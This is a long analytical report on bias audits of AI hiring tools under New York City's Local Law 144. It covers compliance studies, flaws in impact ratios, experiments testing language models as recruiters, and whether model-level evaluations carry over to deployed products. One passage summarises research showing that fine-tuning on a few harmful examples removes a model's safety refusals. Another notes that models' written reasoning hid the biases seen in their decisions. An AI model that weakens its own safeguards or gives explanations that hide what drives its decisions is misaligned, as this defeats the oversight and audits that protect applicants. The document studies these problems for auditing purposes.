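For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues randomly sampled 391 employers from a list made up mainly of companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, they had 155 students search the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages, as a job applicant might, for a bias audit and the notice that applicants are supposed to receive. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers whether the students had missed anything.

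They found audits from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices from 13 (3 percent). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit it prefers to keep private. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They could therefore count the employers that complied but not those that broke the law.

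The sample leaned towards employers of graduates, and the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The search also took place about four months after enforcement began. A longer search also found few audits. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published up to November 2024 and collected 44 reports from 31 organisations. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, although an industry report had found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. The law may not apply to much of that software, so the 98 percent figure does not show how many audits should exist.

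### Employers decide whether the law covers them

Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' query, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, because the law covers only employers that rely heavily on a tool's score. Two companies can therefore use the same program and only one of them will need an audit. Applicants cannot see how an employer weighs the score, and they have no formal way to challenge the employer's decision that the law does not apply.

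For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other people who worked with the law, between July 2023 and January 2024. They also read the 46 public comments on the final draft of the city's rules. Civil-society groups had often asked the city to drop the condition that a tool must "substantially assist" a decision, because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry groups wanted to keep it, and the city did. Several interviewees thought the condition gave employers too much discretion. The group was small, and people who sell audits gain from a law that covers more tools, but the interviewees' account is consistent with the 23 employers' replies.

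This weakness lies in the rules around the criterion, since an impact ratio is the same however much weight the employer gives the score. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Some employers would then pay for audits of tools that barely affect their decisions. But if an employer was known to use such a system and had posted no audit, an applicant or inspector could conclude that something was wrong.

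### What the published audits contain

The 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected contain 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the old federal rule of thumb. All of these low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. Wright and colleagues had earlier found that at least 96 percent of 386 published ratios were above 0.8.

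The two findings sound contradictory, but one counts audits and the other counts ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and fourteen for the combinations. The highest group in each of these three sets always has a ratio of 1, which leaves 20 that can be lower. If each of the 20 had a 3 percent chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, the share of audits with at least one low ratio would be

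1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46 percent.

Many tools that treat most groups evenly would fail if they had to meet a pass mark in every category, sometimes because of chance results in small groups.

Missing data make the ratios harder to interpret. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several there were far more unknown applicants than known ones. The city's method leaves these people out of the calculation. To show how much they could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far a group's selection rate could move if all of them belonged to that group:

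s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Here n is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, s is how many of them the tool selected, and x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown.

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, and another 200 applicants did not state their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.90. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would fall from 45 to 30 percent and the ratio to 0.60. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

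On this extreme assumption, 70 percent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really be below 0.8. The figure drops to 28 percent if the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones. Both percentages show that a reassuring ratio can depend heavily on people the audit left out, but neither is an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

Audits that pool data from several employers can hide a disparity at one of them. Readers of these audits often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. Some employers' reports contained identical results that seemed to come from a single analysis.

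In 16 percent of the reports, the auditor used test data instead of records of real applicants. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, which gives every group about the same scores, so the resulting ratios did not measure anything about the hiring tool.

Auditors did not all calculate the ratio in the same way. Under the city's definition it cannot be higher than 1, but 54 percent of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1. If a tool selects 50 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the correct ratio for men is 0.80. An auditor who compares both groups with men will instead report 1.0 for men and 1.25 for women, and a reader looking for low ratios will not find one.

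Auditors told Groves and colleagues that getting the records was often the hardest part of an audit, because the employer hires the auditor but the vendor usually holds the data. Auditors often inferred applicants' race and sex from their names, although the rules prohibit this. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male. Another interviewee said a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the law lets an audit exclude certain periods as long as the report discloses the choice. The rules also leave auditors to work out what access they need and how to interpret the evidence.

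Many of these faults come from how the city wrote the criterion. A better version would require audits to use each employer's own records and cut-off, and to show how much the missing data could change each ratio. Gerchick and colleagues also want auditors to report how the tool treated applicants whose race or sex is unknown. Where auditors ignore the rules, as with guessing sex and race from names, someone needs to check the audits, because better wording would not help.

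### The missing pass mark

Although Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, employers often behave as if it did. Nine of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed called the four-fifths rule a flawed target that they had to address for their clients. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

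The criterion itself sets no minimum. Wright and colleagues suggest that a better law could set one, even an arbitrary and blunt one. Illinois instead amended its human-rights law, effective January 2026, to prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment and require notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

Adding a floor to the current New York law could backfire, apart from the risk that employers would treat it as a quota. An employer that expected to fall below the floor would have a stronger reason to decide that the law didn't cover its tool. The city would first need to stop employers from avoiding the law this way.

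### Why an employer might hide a poor result

Publishing a low ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim. Wright and colleagues argue that a lawsuit could cost an employer far more than the penalty for publishing nothing, which is at most $1,500 a day for a continuing violation, or $547,500 a year. The case they cite is a weak example, because iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software rejected older applicants, settled for $365,000, less than the maximum penalty for a year. But an employer also considers how likely each cost is. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaint to the city under the law when they published their study, so the chance of a fine must have seemed very small. Even a modest risk of a lawsuit could then make publishing nothing the cheaper choice.

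Some evidence suggests that employers withhold audit results. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to post the results. Other interviewees believed that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule, which is hard to reconcile with the high ratios in the first published audits. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool. If employers withhold their worst results, the public record makes hiring software look fairer than it is, but outsiders haven't seen enough unpublished audits to estimate by how much.

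The federal government retreated from disparate-impact enforcement in April 2025, which changed the legal risk, although applicants can still sue. If fear of federal enforcement was a major reason employers hid audits, more audits should have appeared since then. Researchers could test this by repeating the search by Gerchick and colleagues, which ended in November 2024. A good ratio would not protect a company from every claim. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a suit against the vendor Eightfold over whether its scores count as consumer reports, which carry separate legal duties.

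Any criterion would have this problem if employers had to publish evidence against themselves and nobody checked whether they did. Lawmakers could offer a safe harbour that protects an employer from liability for a disparity its audit revealed, perhaps for long enough to fix it. But rejected applicants would then lose evidence they could have used. Gerchick and colleagues prefer to make it harder for employers to stay silent, by requiring them to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool.

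### Enforcement that waits for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. Applicants who do not know that a tool scored them are unlikely to complain. The students in the Cornell search clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for notices and 19 looking for audits, usually without success. They were told to save anything that might be relevant, and only 31 percent of the documents they thought might be audits turned out to be audits. None of the audit reports explained the results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

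In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. It called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies, as *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. Some of these may not have been actual violations, but the comparison suggests that the department missed problems at companies it had reviewed.

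The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these bias audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. In November 2026, WilmerHale told its clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* to expect more aggressive action in general from the department, which has more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated tools affect employees.

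Weak enforcement is a fault of the regime, and a bigger staff could partly correct it. Inspectors could check every large employer's website without waiting for a complaint. But to challenge an employer that claims to be exempt, they would need to see how its recruiters use the scores, which they cannot learn from a website.

### The defenders' reply

People who defend the law argue that it was a first attempt and that later laws can build on it. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better". The law gave employers a formula, a list of groups and a required summary for public bias audits of hiring software, which previously had no common method. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm, Eticas, built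 to apply the city's method. To help other cities write better rules, they also describe the method's problems, including unreliable data and gaps in the groups it covers.

The law also created a market for audits. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors in their collection. The firms that Groves and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what an auditor should do. They offered to prepare clients for an audit, perform it, advise on its findings or certify that someone had done it properly, and some offered several of these services to the same client. Others thought that an auditor should never give advice, and two pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. In a few early cases, an employer had its own staff do the audit and argued that a separate department was independent enough.

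Some employers did change their practices. One told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to comply with the law. Auditors described clients who at first insisted that they must have sent the wrong data, then accepted the results and began to document their systems. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers measure their tools and discuss whether they need them. That is plausible, though much of the evidence comes from people who sell auditing services. Dropping a tool also sends applicants back to human recruiters, whose selection rates the law does not require anyone to publish.

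The public record is the defenders' strongest argument, because researchers could not have found most of the faults described here without it. But reports are easily lost from that record, because employers and auditors sometimes replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of those seemed to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

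### Data that would show whether selection became fairer

A rise in the published ratios would not prove that employers had changed their practices, since those with poor results could stop publishing. A vendor could also raise the ratios by evening out scores around the median, which the city's method uses as its cutoff, without changing the top of the ranking.

Researchers would need the number of applicants and selections in each group, at the employer's real cut-off, for some years before and after enforcement began in July 2023, both from employers that publish audits and from those that consider themselves exempt. Because the law covers only one city, they could compare the change in an employer's New York jobs with the change in similar jobs elsewhere. Suppose the impact ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.84 in New York and from 0.77 to 0.82 in the same company's Chicago office. The law's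 estimated effect is then 0.03, which is the New York rise of 0.08 minus the Chicago rise of 0.05. This estimate would be too low if the company switched to a fairer tool in both cities because of the New York law, so the researchers should also include employers with no jobs in New York.

Researchers would also need to know whom employers hired, including employers that had dropped their tools, and how well those people did the job. Otherwise they would count an employer that replaced a useful test with random selection as a success.

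Researchers can collect some evidence without employers' help by sending out pairs of fictitious applications, identical except for names suggesting a different race or sex, and counting the invitations to interview. Economists have long used this method to detect discrimination by human recruiters, and it works just as well on employers that say the law does not apply to them. It would miss a tool that marks people down for employment gaps, because both applications in a pair would have the same gaps. To detect such a tool, researchers need employers' records, which the city could require employers to keep and file.

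## Whether a result about a model holds for its uses

A developer may train and test a language model, a software vendor may build a hiring tool on it, and an employer may use the tool to choose whom to interview. If each company could rely on the previous company's audits, none would have to repeat expensive tests. But a result about the model may not hold for the hiring tool, and a result about the tool may not hold at every employer.

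### The two kinds of criteria compared

The table compares a typical criterion for help with biological weapons with a typical criterion for discrimination in hiring.

| | Biological weapons | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | A model, with and without its safeguards | A selection process, including the cut-off and what recruiters do with the scores |
| Harm | Rare, with possibly thousands of deaths | Frequent, with one person at a time losing a chance of a job |
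| Comparison | What people could do without the model | How the most selected group fared |
| Source of the limit | Mostly the developer's own policy | Discrimination law, official guidance and the courts |
| Data, and who holds them | Test and trial results, held by the developer and its evaluators | Applicants' records, held by the employer and the vendor |
| Timing | Before release, and again when the model or its safeguards change | Once enough people have applied, then at intervals |
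| Costlier mistake | Clearing a dangerous model | Less clear, because both mistakes hurt applicants |

Clearing a dangerous model could contribute to many deaths, so the developer should bear the burden of proof. In hiring, the harm from wrongly clearing a tool is closer to the harm from wrongly rejecting one. Clearing a biased tool may deprive thousands of people of a fair chance, but rejecting a good one may send them back to human recruiters, who also discriminate. A court can compensate a rejected applicant, and an employer can replace a bad tool.

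The data also become available at different times. The developer has the model before anyone has applied for a job through it. The employer has the applications but can usually reach the model only through the vendor. Nobody can calculate an impact ratio from biology tests, however thorough they are, and years of similar selection rates across groups would not show whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

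Some criteria don't fit neatly into either column. For example, encouragement of self-harm is a single kind of harm, and a developer can test for it in any product. But it may happen often, and the evidence may come from users' conversations after release.

### One model from developer to employer

Suppose a vendor builds a tool that uses a developer's language model to rank job applicants, and a delivery company buys the tool to hire depot managers. The company receives 600 applications and interviews the 60 people with the highest scores.

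The developer's capability evaluation tests whether the model can help an amateur with a pathogen or break into a network, and whether its filters resist attack. The delivery company could not sensibly test any of this itself. But the evaluation doesn't show whether a candidate with a high score is likely to be a good depot manager.

The vendor decides which version of the model to use, what instructions to give it, whether it sees applicants' names, and whether it scores them one at a time or compares them. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested how much such choices matter, using 210 résumés for 14 jobs, four models and six ways of asking for a judgement. Numerical scores generally separated stronger from weaker qualifications better than a simple pass or fail did. When a model compared two résumés, its choice depended on which one came first. There was little or no bias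 linked to names. A vendor could run tests like these before it had any customers.

An audit should also check whether the tool works at all. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2023) told the NTIA that many assessments concentrate on bias and neglect whether a system is fit for its purpose. It also warned against judging a whole system by one element alone, and pointed to a scheme in which audits of the company's governance, the model and the application inform one another.

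Other questions need the delivery company's own records, because only these show who applied, how many women were among the top 60, whether recruiters overrode the ranking, and whether the people hired did well. The vendor may hold some of these records, but it did not choose the cut-off or write the job requirements.

### Experiments with language models as recruiters

Researchers have tested whether a bias result carries over to other uses by giving models job applications that differ only in the name or another sign of race or sex. The results vary with almost everything a vendor or employer can change.

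Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used 24,024 pairs of made-up applicants for real entry-level jobs to test whom 14 models would invite to a telephone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, invited applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. Each of the 13 later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. The 3.01-point gap came from a small Llama model, while a bigger one released four months later showed no clear gap. A vendor that upgraded its model but kept the old audit report could therefore be wrong even about which group the tool favoured.

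How much a gap in selection rates matters depends on the share of applicants the employer selects. If a tool accepts 50 percent of one group and 2.12 points fewer of another, the impact ratio is 0.96. If it accepts 10 percent of the first group and the gap stays the same, the ratio is 0.79, just below four-fifths. The developer cannot know in advance where each employer will set the cutoff.

The text surrounding a task can also change how biased a model is. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found almost no bias when they ran simple tests and told the models not to discriminate. They then added a real company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions against bias, one model's gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Three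 leading commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking those models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent.

The gaps always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, and the models' written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. An auditor who read the explanations instead of comparing decisions would have missed the gaps. Karvonen and Marks reduced them to less than 2.5 points by altering how the models represented race and sex internally, which a vendor that rents a model through the developer's interface usually cannot do.

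Newer models may do better. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models on hiring, lending and emergency medicine, varying only the names. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four candidates at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For hiring, the researchers could also rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, but they had too little data to do so for lending or medicine.

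Being first in the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average. That was about twice the largest effect of race in the rankings, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. A vendor can deal with this by shuffling the list and averaging several rankings, but an auditor who only swapped names would not know that the vendor needed to. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models always rated two applications as tied when they were identical except for the candidate's race or a hobby, so the most obvious side-by-side test gave no information about bias.

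These results don't contradict those of Karvonen and Marks, because the 2026 study used deliberately minimal prompts with no description of a company's culture. Researchers would have to repeat the company-context test on the newer models to find out whether the gaps have disappeared.

The direction of bias can also depend on which output the auditor measures. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, keeping work history, education and skills the same but varying signs of sex and ethnicity. Five mostly older models estimated salaries 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher on average for the male versions, whether prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. But most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women when choosing whom to interview. Part of the salary gap came from wording,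 because the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female ones "empathetic". When the wording was identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one acting as the senior expert.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found a similar problem with the format of the question. It gave 18 models anonymised résumés containing subtle cultural clues, and overall bias differed substantially between comparing résumés head-to-head and scoring them for a shortlist. Asking for reasons tended to increase bias, whereas Karvonen and Marks saw the opposite in one of their set-ups. The job matters as well. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model rated well-qualified human-resources résumés higher when they had a man's or woman's name than when they had no name, while another rated an underqualified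 résumé for a fraud-related job lower when it had a name.

Removing names helps in some cases. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), set in Japan, found that five models favoured women even when told to ignore names and gender, and that deleting the name removed nearly all of the effect. But Karvonen and Marks found that models also responded to membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college. Names can also affect hiring judgements earlier, when résumés are summarised. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined nearly one million résumé summaries and found that differences in framing linked to names made later hiring judgements less stable. If a vendor hides names only from the ranking step, names may still affect the ranking through the summaries.

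Tests further from hiring are even less useful as a guide. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared abstract tests of gender bias with realistic writing tasks, such as bedtime stories. The least biased of seven models on the abstract tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than chance. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (2024) found that several common measures poorly predicted selection gaps in résumé screening. Another measure predicted them well, with a correlation of at least 0.86, so an indirect test can be informative if someone has checked it against the decision it is meant to predict.

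### Equal treatment of names and unequal selection rates

A model can produce a low impact ratio even if changing applicants' names has no effect on its decisions. Suppose the delivery company's tool accepts everyone with a transport manager's licence, which 60 percent of applicants in one group and 42 percent in another hold. Changing the names wouldn't change who is accepted, but the impact ratio would be 0.70. The company would have to show that depot managers need the licence, which can't be established by testing the underlying model.

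In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models and their own product on about 10,000 real candidate-job pairings, with names and other personal details removed. The lowest impact ratio for any racial group ranged from 0.640 to 0.809 across the language models and was 0.957 for the researchers' product. Their product was also better at predicting which candidates employers had advanced.

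The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells that product, so they had an interest in the result. Some of the groups were also small. GPT-4o's lowest ratio, 0.774 for Native American candidates, had a margin of error of 0.071, so the true figure could have been above 0.8. The study is still a useful warning to employers who think passing a name-swapping test, or hiding the names, guarantees even selection rates.

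### A vendor's average and an employer's vacancy

The best evidence on whether a vendor's result holds for individual employers comes from pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on how they played online games. Its tools were not language models. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

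Across all the applications, pymetrics recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. An auditor who pooled the data would have found no group with a ratio below 0.8. But pymetrics trained its models for particular roles, using the employer's current staff as examples of success. When the researchers looked at each position separately, they found a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data. About a quarter of the applications from Black applicants went to those 82 positions.

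Bommasani and colleagues therefore want auditors to measure each position separately. They note that New York City's official example of a bias audit seems to merge data from several employers. Even an employer with three years of sufficient data may rely on a merged audit if it contributes those data, according to the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

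But more than half of the 1,746 positions had too little data on Black applicants for a separate analysis. An employer that audits only its own vacancies also cannot detect some problems that are visible in the vendor's combined records. Of the people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics, 4 percent were not recommended for any of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

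### Tools, fine-tuning and dangerous capabilities

Results about a model's dangerous capabilities may not hold for its uses, because customers can add to the model. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques such as giving a model tools, better instructions or extra training. Most raised scores on the relevant test as much as using five times the computing power for training would have. An evaluator who tested a model without a web browser or the ability to run code may therefore have underestimated the capabilities of a product that has both.

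Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can also weaken a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with most harmful requests. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened its refusals, though less. A vendor that fine-tunes a model on past hiring decisions could therefore weaken its refusals by accident, so the vendor should test them again.

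Evaluators can test in advance for some of the changes users may make to a model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers did this before the company released its gpt-oss models for download. They trained a model to be as capable as they could make it in hacking and in biology, giving it web browsing for the biology tasks. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold.

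Results about dangerous capabilities transfer better to a more restricted product than bias results do. Testing a model for a dangerous capability with strong tools and extra training sets an approximate ceiling on what it can do. If the model stays below a threshold under those conditions, it should also stay below it inside a hiring tool that can only read résumés and return a score. The ceiling may not hold after someone invents a better tool or training method. Bias tests set no such ceiling, because nobody knows which combination of prompt, job and applicants would produce the largest gap between groups, and the direction of the gap can reverse.

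### The cost of testing everything again

Repeating every test for every customer would be wasteful. If the vendor had 400 customers and each commissioned the cheapest frontier audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, at $300,000, together they would spend $120 million examining the same model. Small employers could not afford the audit. Scarce biology specialists would do the same work 400 times, and their findings would not depend on whether the customer was hiring depot managers or nurses.

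An employer that has the records can easily check a selection rate. The objection to repeating the check is mostly about sample size, since a company that hires one depot manager a year may never have enough applicants for a reliable figure. For such a company, a pooled audit of similar jobs is better than no evidence.

A general certificate carries the danger Desai described, that buyers mistake a narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system. A manager at the delivery company may read "independently audited for safety and bias" and not ask whether anyone tested the tool on depot managers. The developer can truthfully say that it never claimed to have tested hiring, the vendor that it relied on the developer's tests, and the employer that it bought a certified product. Goodman wanted agencies to identify high-risk systems through assessments tailored to deployment and use, which would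 make it harder for the developer, vendor and employer to use a general certificate as an excuse.

Both concerns are reasonable, and they apply to different tests. The delivery company has strong reason to run a cheap test whose result depends on its applicants, but little reason to repeat an expensive one that would give the same result for any applicants.

### When an auditor can rely on an earlier result

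Before relying on a report about an outside payroll processor, a company's financial auditor must check that the report meets the needs of the audit. A "type 1" report covers only whether the processor had suitable controls in place on a particular date. A "type 2" report also covers whether those controls worked over a period, and the auditor needs a type 2 report to rely on the controls.

A company's auditor who uses another auditor's report on an outside processor checks that the report covers the same period as the accounts, reads about any failures, and considers the other auditor's competence and independence. The company's auditor also tests the controls that remain with the company, such as telling the processor when an employee leaves. If the report leaves out a subcontractor, the company's auditor may need separate evidence about that subcontractor. The company's auditor remains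 responsible for the opinion on the accounts and, under the PCAOB's standard AS 2601, may not cite the processor's auditor as part of the basis for it.

US rules on employment tests contain a similar idea. The 1978 guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013) sometimes let an employer rely on a validity study by another employer or the test's publisher. The version for federal contractors (Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, 2012) requires that the study clearly show the test is valid, that people in the two jobs do substantially the same main tasks, and that there be evidence of fairness for each group that makes up a significant part of the labour market of the employer relying on the study. These conditions are sensible for relying on someone else's AI result, even if the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) rescinds the guidelines, but the AI tool has to match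 as well as the job.

Suppose the delivery company's auditor receives three reports. The first is the developer's evaluation of dangerous capabilities. The auditor can rely on it if a competent, independent evaluator tested the version of the model used in the product, with tools at least as powerful as the product's, and if the vendor has not fine-tuned the model or removed its filters. If the vendor later adds a chat window where recruiters can ask the model anything, the auditor should check that the filters cover it.

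The second report is the vendor's name-swapping test. If the vendor used its current model and instructions, the same kind of output, and realistic job descriptions, including one like the depot manager's, the auditor can use the test as evidence that names do not affect the scores. The contract should require the vendor to announce any change to the model or instructions. Otherwise, the delivery company may not know that the report is out of date.

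The third report is a bias audit that pools data from all the vendor's customers. The pooled data can help the auditor decide where to look, but they cannot replace the ratio for the company's own 600 applicants at its cut-off of 60. None of the three reports can show that the score predicts good work as a depot manager, so the company needs its own validity study or one it can properly borrow. If the company had received only 25 applications, the auditor could report the pooled figure, as long as they stated that the figure described other employers' applicants and that the company's own selection rates were still unknown.

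## Whether standards can be written in time, and what NIST and others are doing

To rely on earlier results, the delivery company's auditor had to borrow rules from payroll audits and employment tests. A consensus standard could give every auditor the same rules for AI, but ISO expects a standard to take about three years from first proposal to publication. When ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, OpenAI's best public model was GPT-4. A committee that began work that month on a standard test for such models would be finishing about now, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

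Drafting, argument and voting take up much of the time. National standards bodies vote on whether to start a project, and the experts they appoint write successive drafts and answer the comments on each. The national bodies then vote on a full draft over 12 weeks. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A final vote, which committees can sometimes skip, takes another eight weeks.

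These steps give objectors the hearing that US policy calls for in a consensus standard, so a committee that cuts them gives people less reason to trust the result. The European committees writing standards for the AI Act accepted this to some degree when they let certain drafts skip the final vote.

A committee can also write in terms general enough to last. ISO/IEC 42001 has stayed applicable through several generations of models because it sets no level of performance. Specific tests go out of date much faster, and the UK AI Security Institute had to build harder simulated networks within months of the first model completing one. The documents that are easiest to keep current are therefore often the least useful to auditors.

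### NIST's Zero Drafts

In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to speed up the early part of the standards process. NIST says people kept telling it that AI standards were needed quickly and required a wider range of expertise than standards committees usually have. Meeting both needs is hard because every new participant brings more comments to resolve. In the pilot, NIST collects many of those comments before the committee starts work.

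NIST asks the public for suggestions, picks a topic and publishes an outline. It takes comments by email and at meetings that outside groups organise, then writes a full draft and revises it after more comments. It submits this "zero draft" to a private standards organisation as a proposal. The organisation can reject the draft, and NIST expects any committee that accepts it to change it.

The pilot covers two topics: public documentation of AI models and datasets, and testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) was an outline, open for comment until October 2025. The full draft followed in July 2026, with comments due by 16 September, and NIST said the next revision might be the last. The TEVV draft was still an outline at the end of July 2026.

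The documentation draft lists the information that "should or could" appear in a public document about a model or dataset. A company buying a hiring tool would benefit if every vendor described its model under the same headings. Because these are guidelines, however, an auditor could report which headings a vendor had left blank but could not fail the vendor for omitting them.

It is too early to tell whether the project will save time. NIST took 16 months to get from the announcement to its first full draft. If it hands that draft over at the end of 2026, the committees would have to finish in about 15 months for the whole project to take no longer than the usual three years. They might manage it because they would start with a thorough text, but they might also reopen questions that NIST thought it had settled.

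### What the TEVV outline leaves to each organisation

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) begins by separating terms that people in AI often mix up. Evaluation means judging something against defined criteria. Testing is a form of evaluation in which the evaluator measures a characteristic by a fixed, repeatable procedure. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use.

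Suppose the delivery company's contract requires that the hiring tool never receives applicants' names. The vendor can verify this before selling the tool. Validating the tool means finding out whether its scores help the company choose good depot managers, which requires knowledge of the job. NIST notes that a model's developer seldom knows how customers will use it, while the customers lack the developer's technical insight. If auditors shared these definitions, they could at least tell from a report whether someone had verified the tool or validated it.

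Under the outline, each organisation would choose its own objectives, turn them into requirements, and select methods that suit its budget and skills, rather than follow prescribed tests. The main text would give guidance on doing this well, for example by consulting interested parties and ensuring that assessors are independent. NIST considers the methods themselves too unsettled to standardise and plans to describe them in an appendix.

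It would also warn auditors about the limits of what they can conclude. Some objectives cannot be assessed rigorously enough for a high-assurance engagement, and there may never be a test for some disputed ethical questions. Results can also go out of date as the system or its surroundings change. NIST therefore wants reports to state what the evaluators could not measure, how uncertain the results are and why they chose their methods.

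If the finished standard contains requirements, an auditor could fail an organisation that never defined its objectives or kept no record of its methods, but would have to pass one that set itself an easy objective and met it. For example, the speech-recognition supplier could aim for good average accuracy across all callers and never calculate the figure for Glasgow.

NIST has had trouble deciding how mature this field is. A March 2026 presentation lists TEVV methods and metrics among the topics that NIST considers urgently needed and ready for standardisation, but the outline describes many of the same methods as too immature for its main text. Conformity assessment and test datasets, two of the things an auditor would most need in order to pass or fail a system, are in a lower group in the presentation that needs more scientific work first.

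### NIST's own guidelines

NIST can publish guidelines much faster than a committee can agree on a standard, because NIST decides the final wording itself. Several of its guidelines now cover AI testing or the risks that tests are meant to find.

The oldest, NIST AI 800-1, covers the misuse of foundation models, for example to make weapons or attack computer networks. NIST released a first draft in July 2024, under President Biden's executive order, and a second in January 2025. The document advises developers to work out how someone might misuse a model, measure that risk, protect the model from theft and respond to misuse after release. The developer decides how much risk is acceptable. NIST (2026), a March overview of the agency's AI work, lists the three later documents in the series but not 800-1, so an auditor should check its status before citing it as current federal advice.

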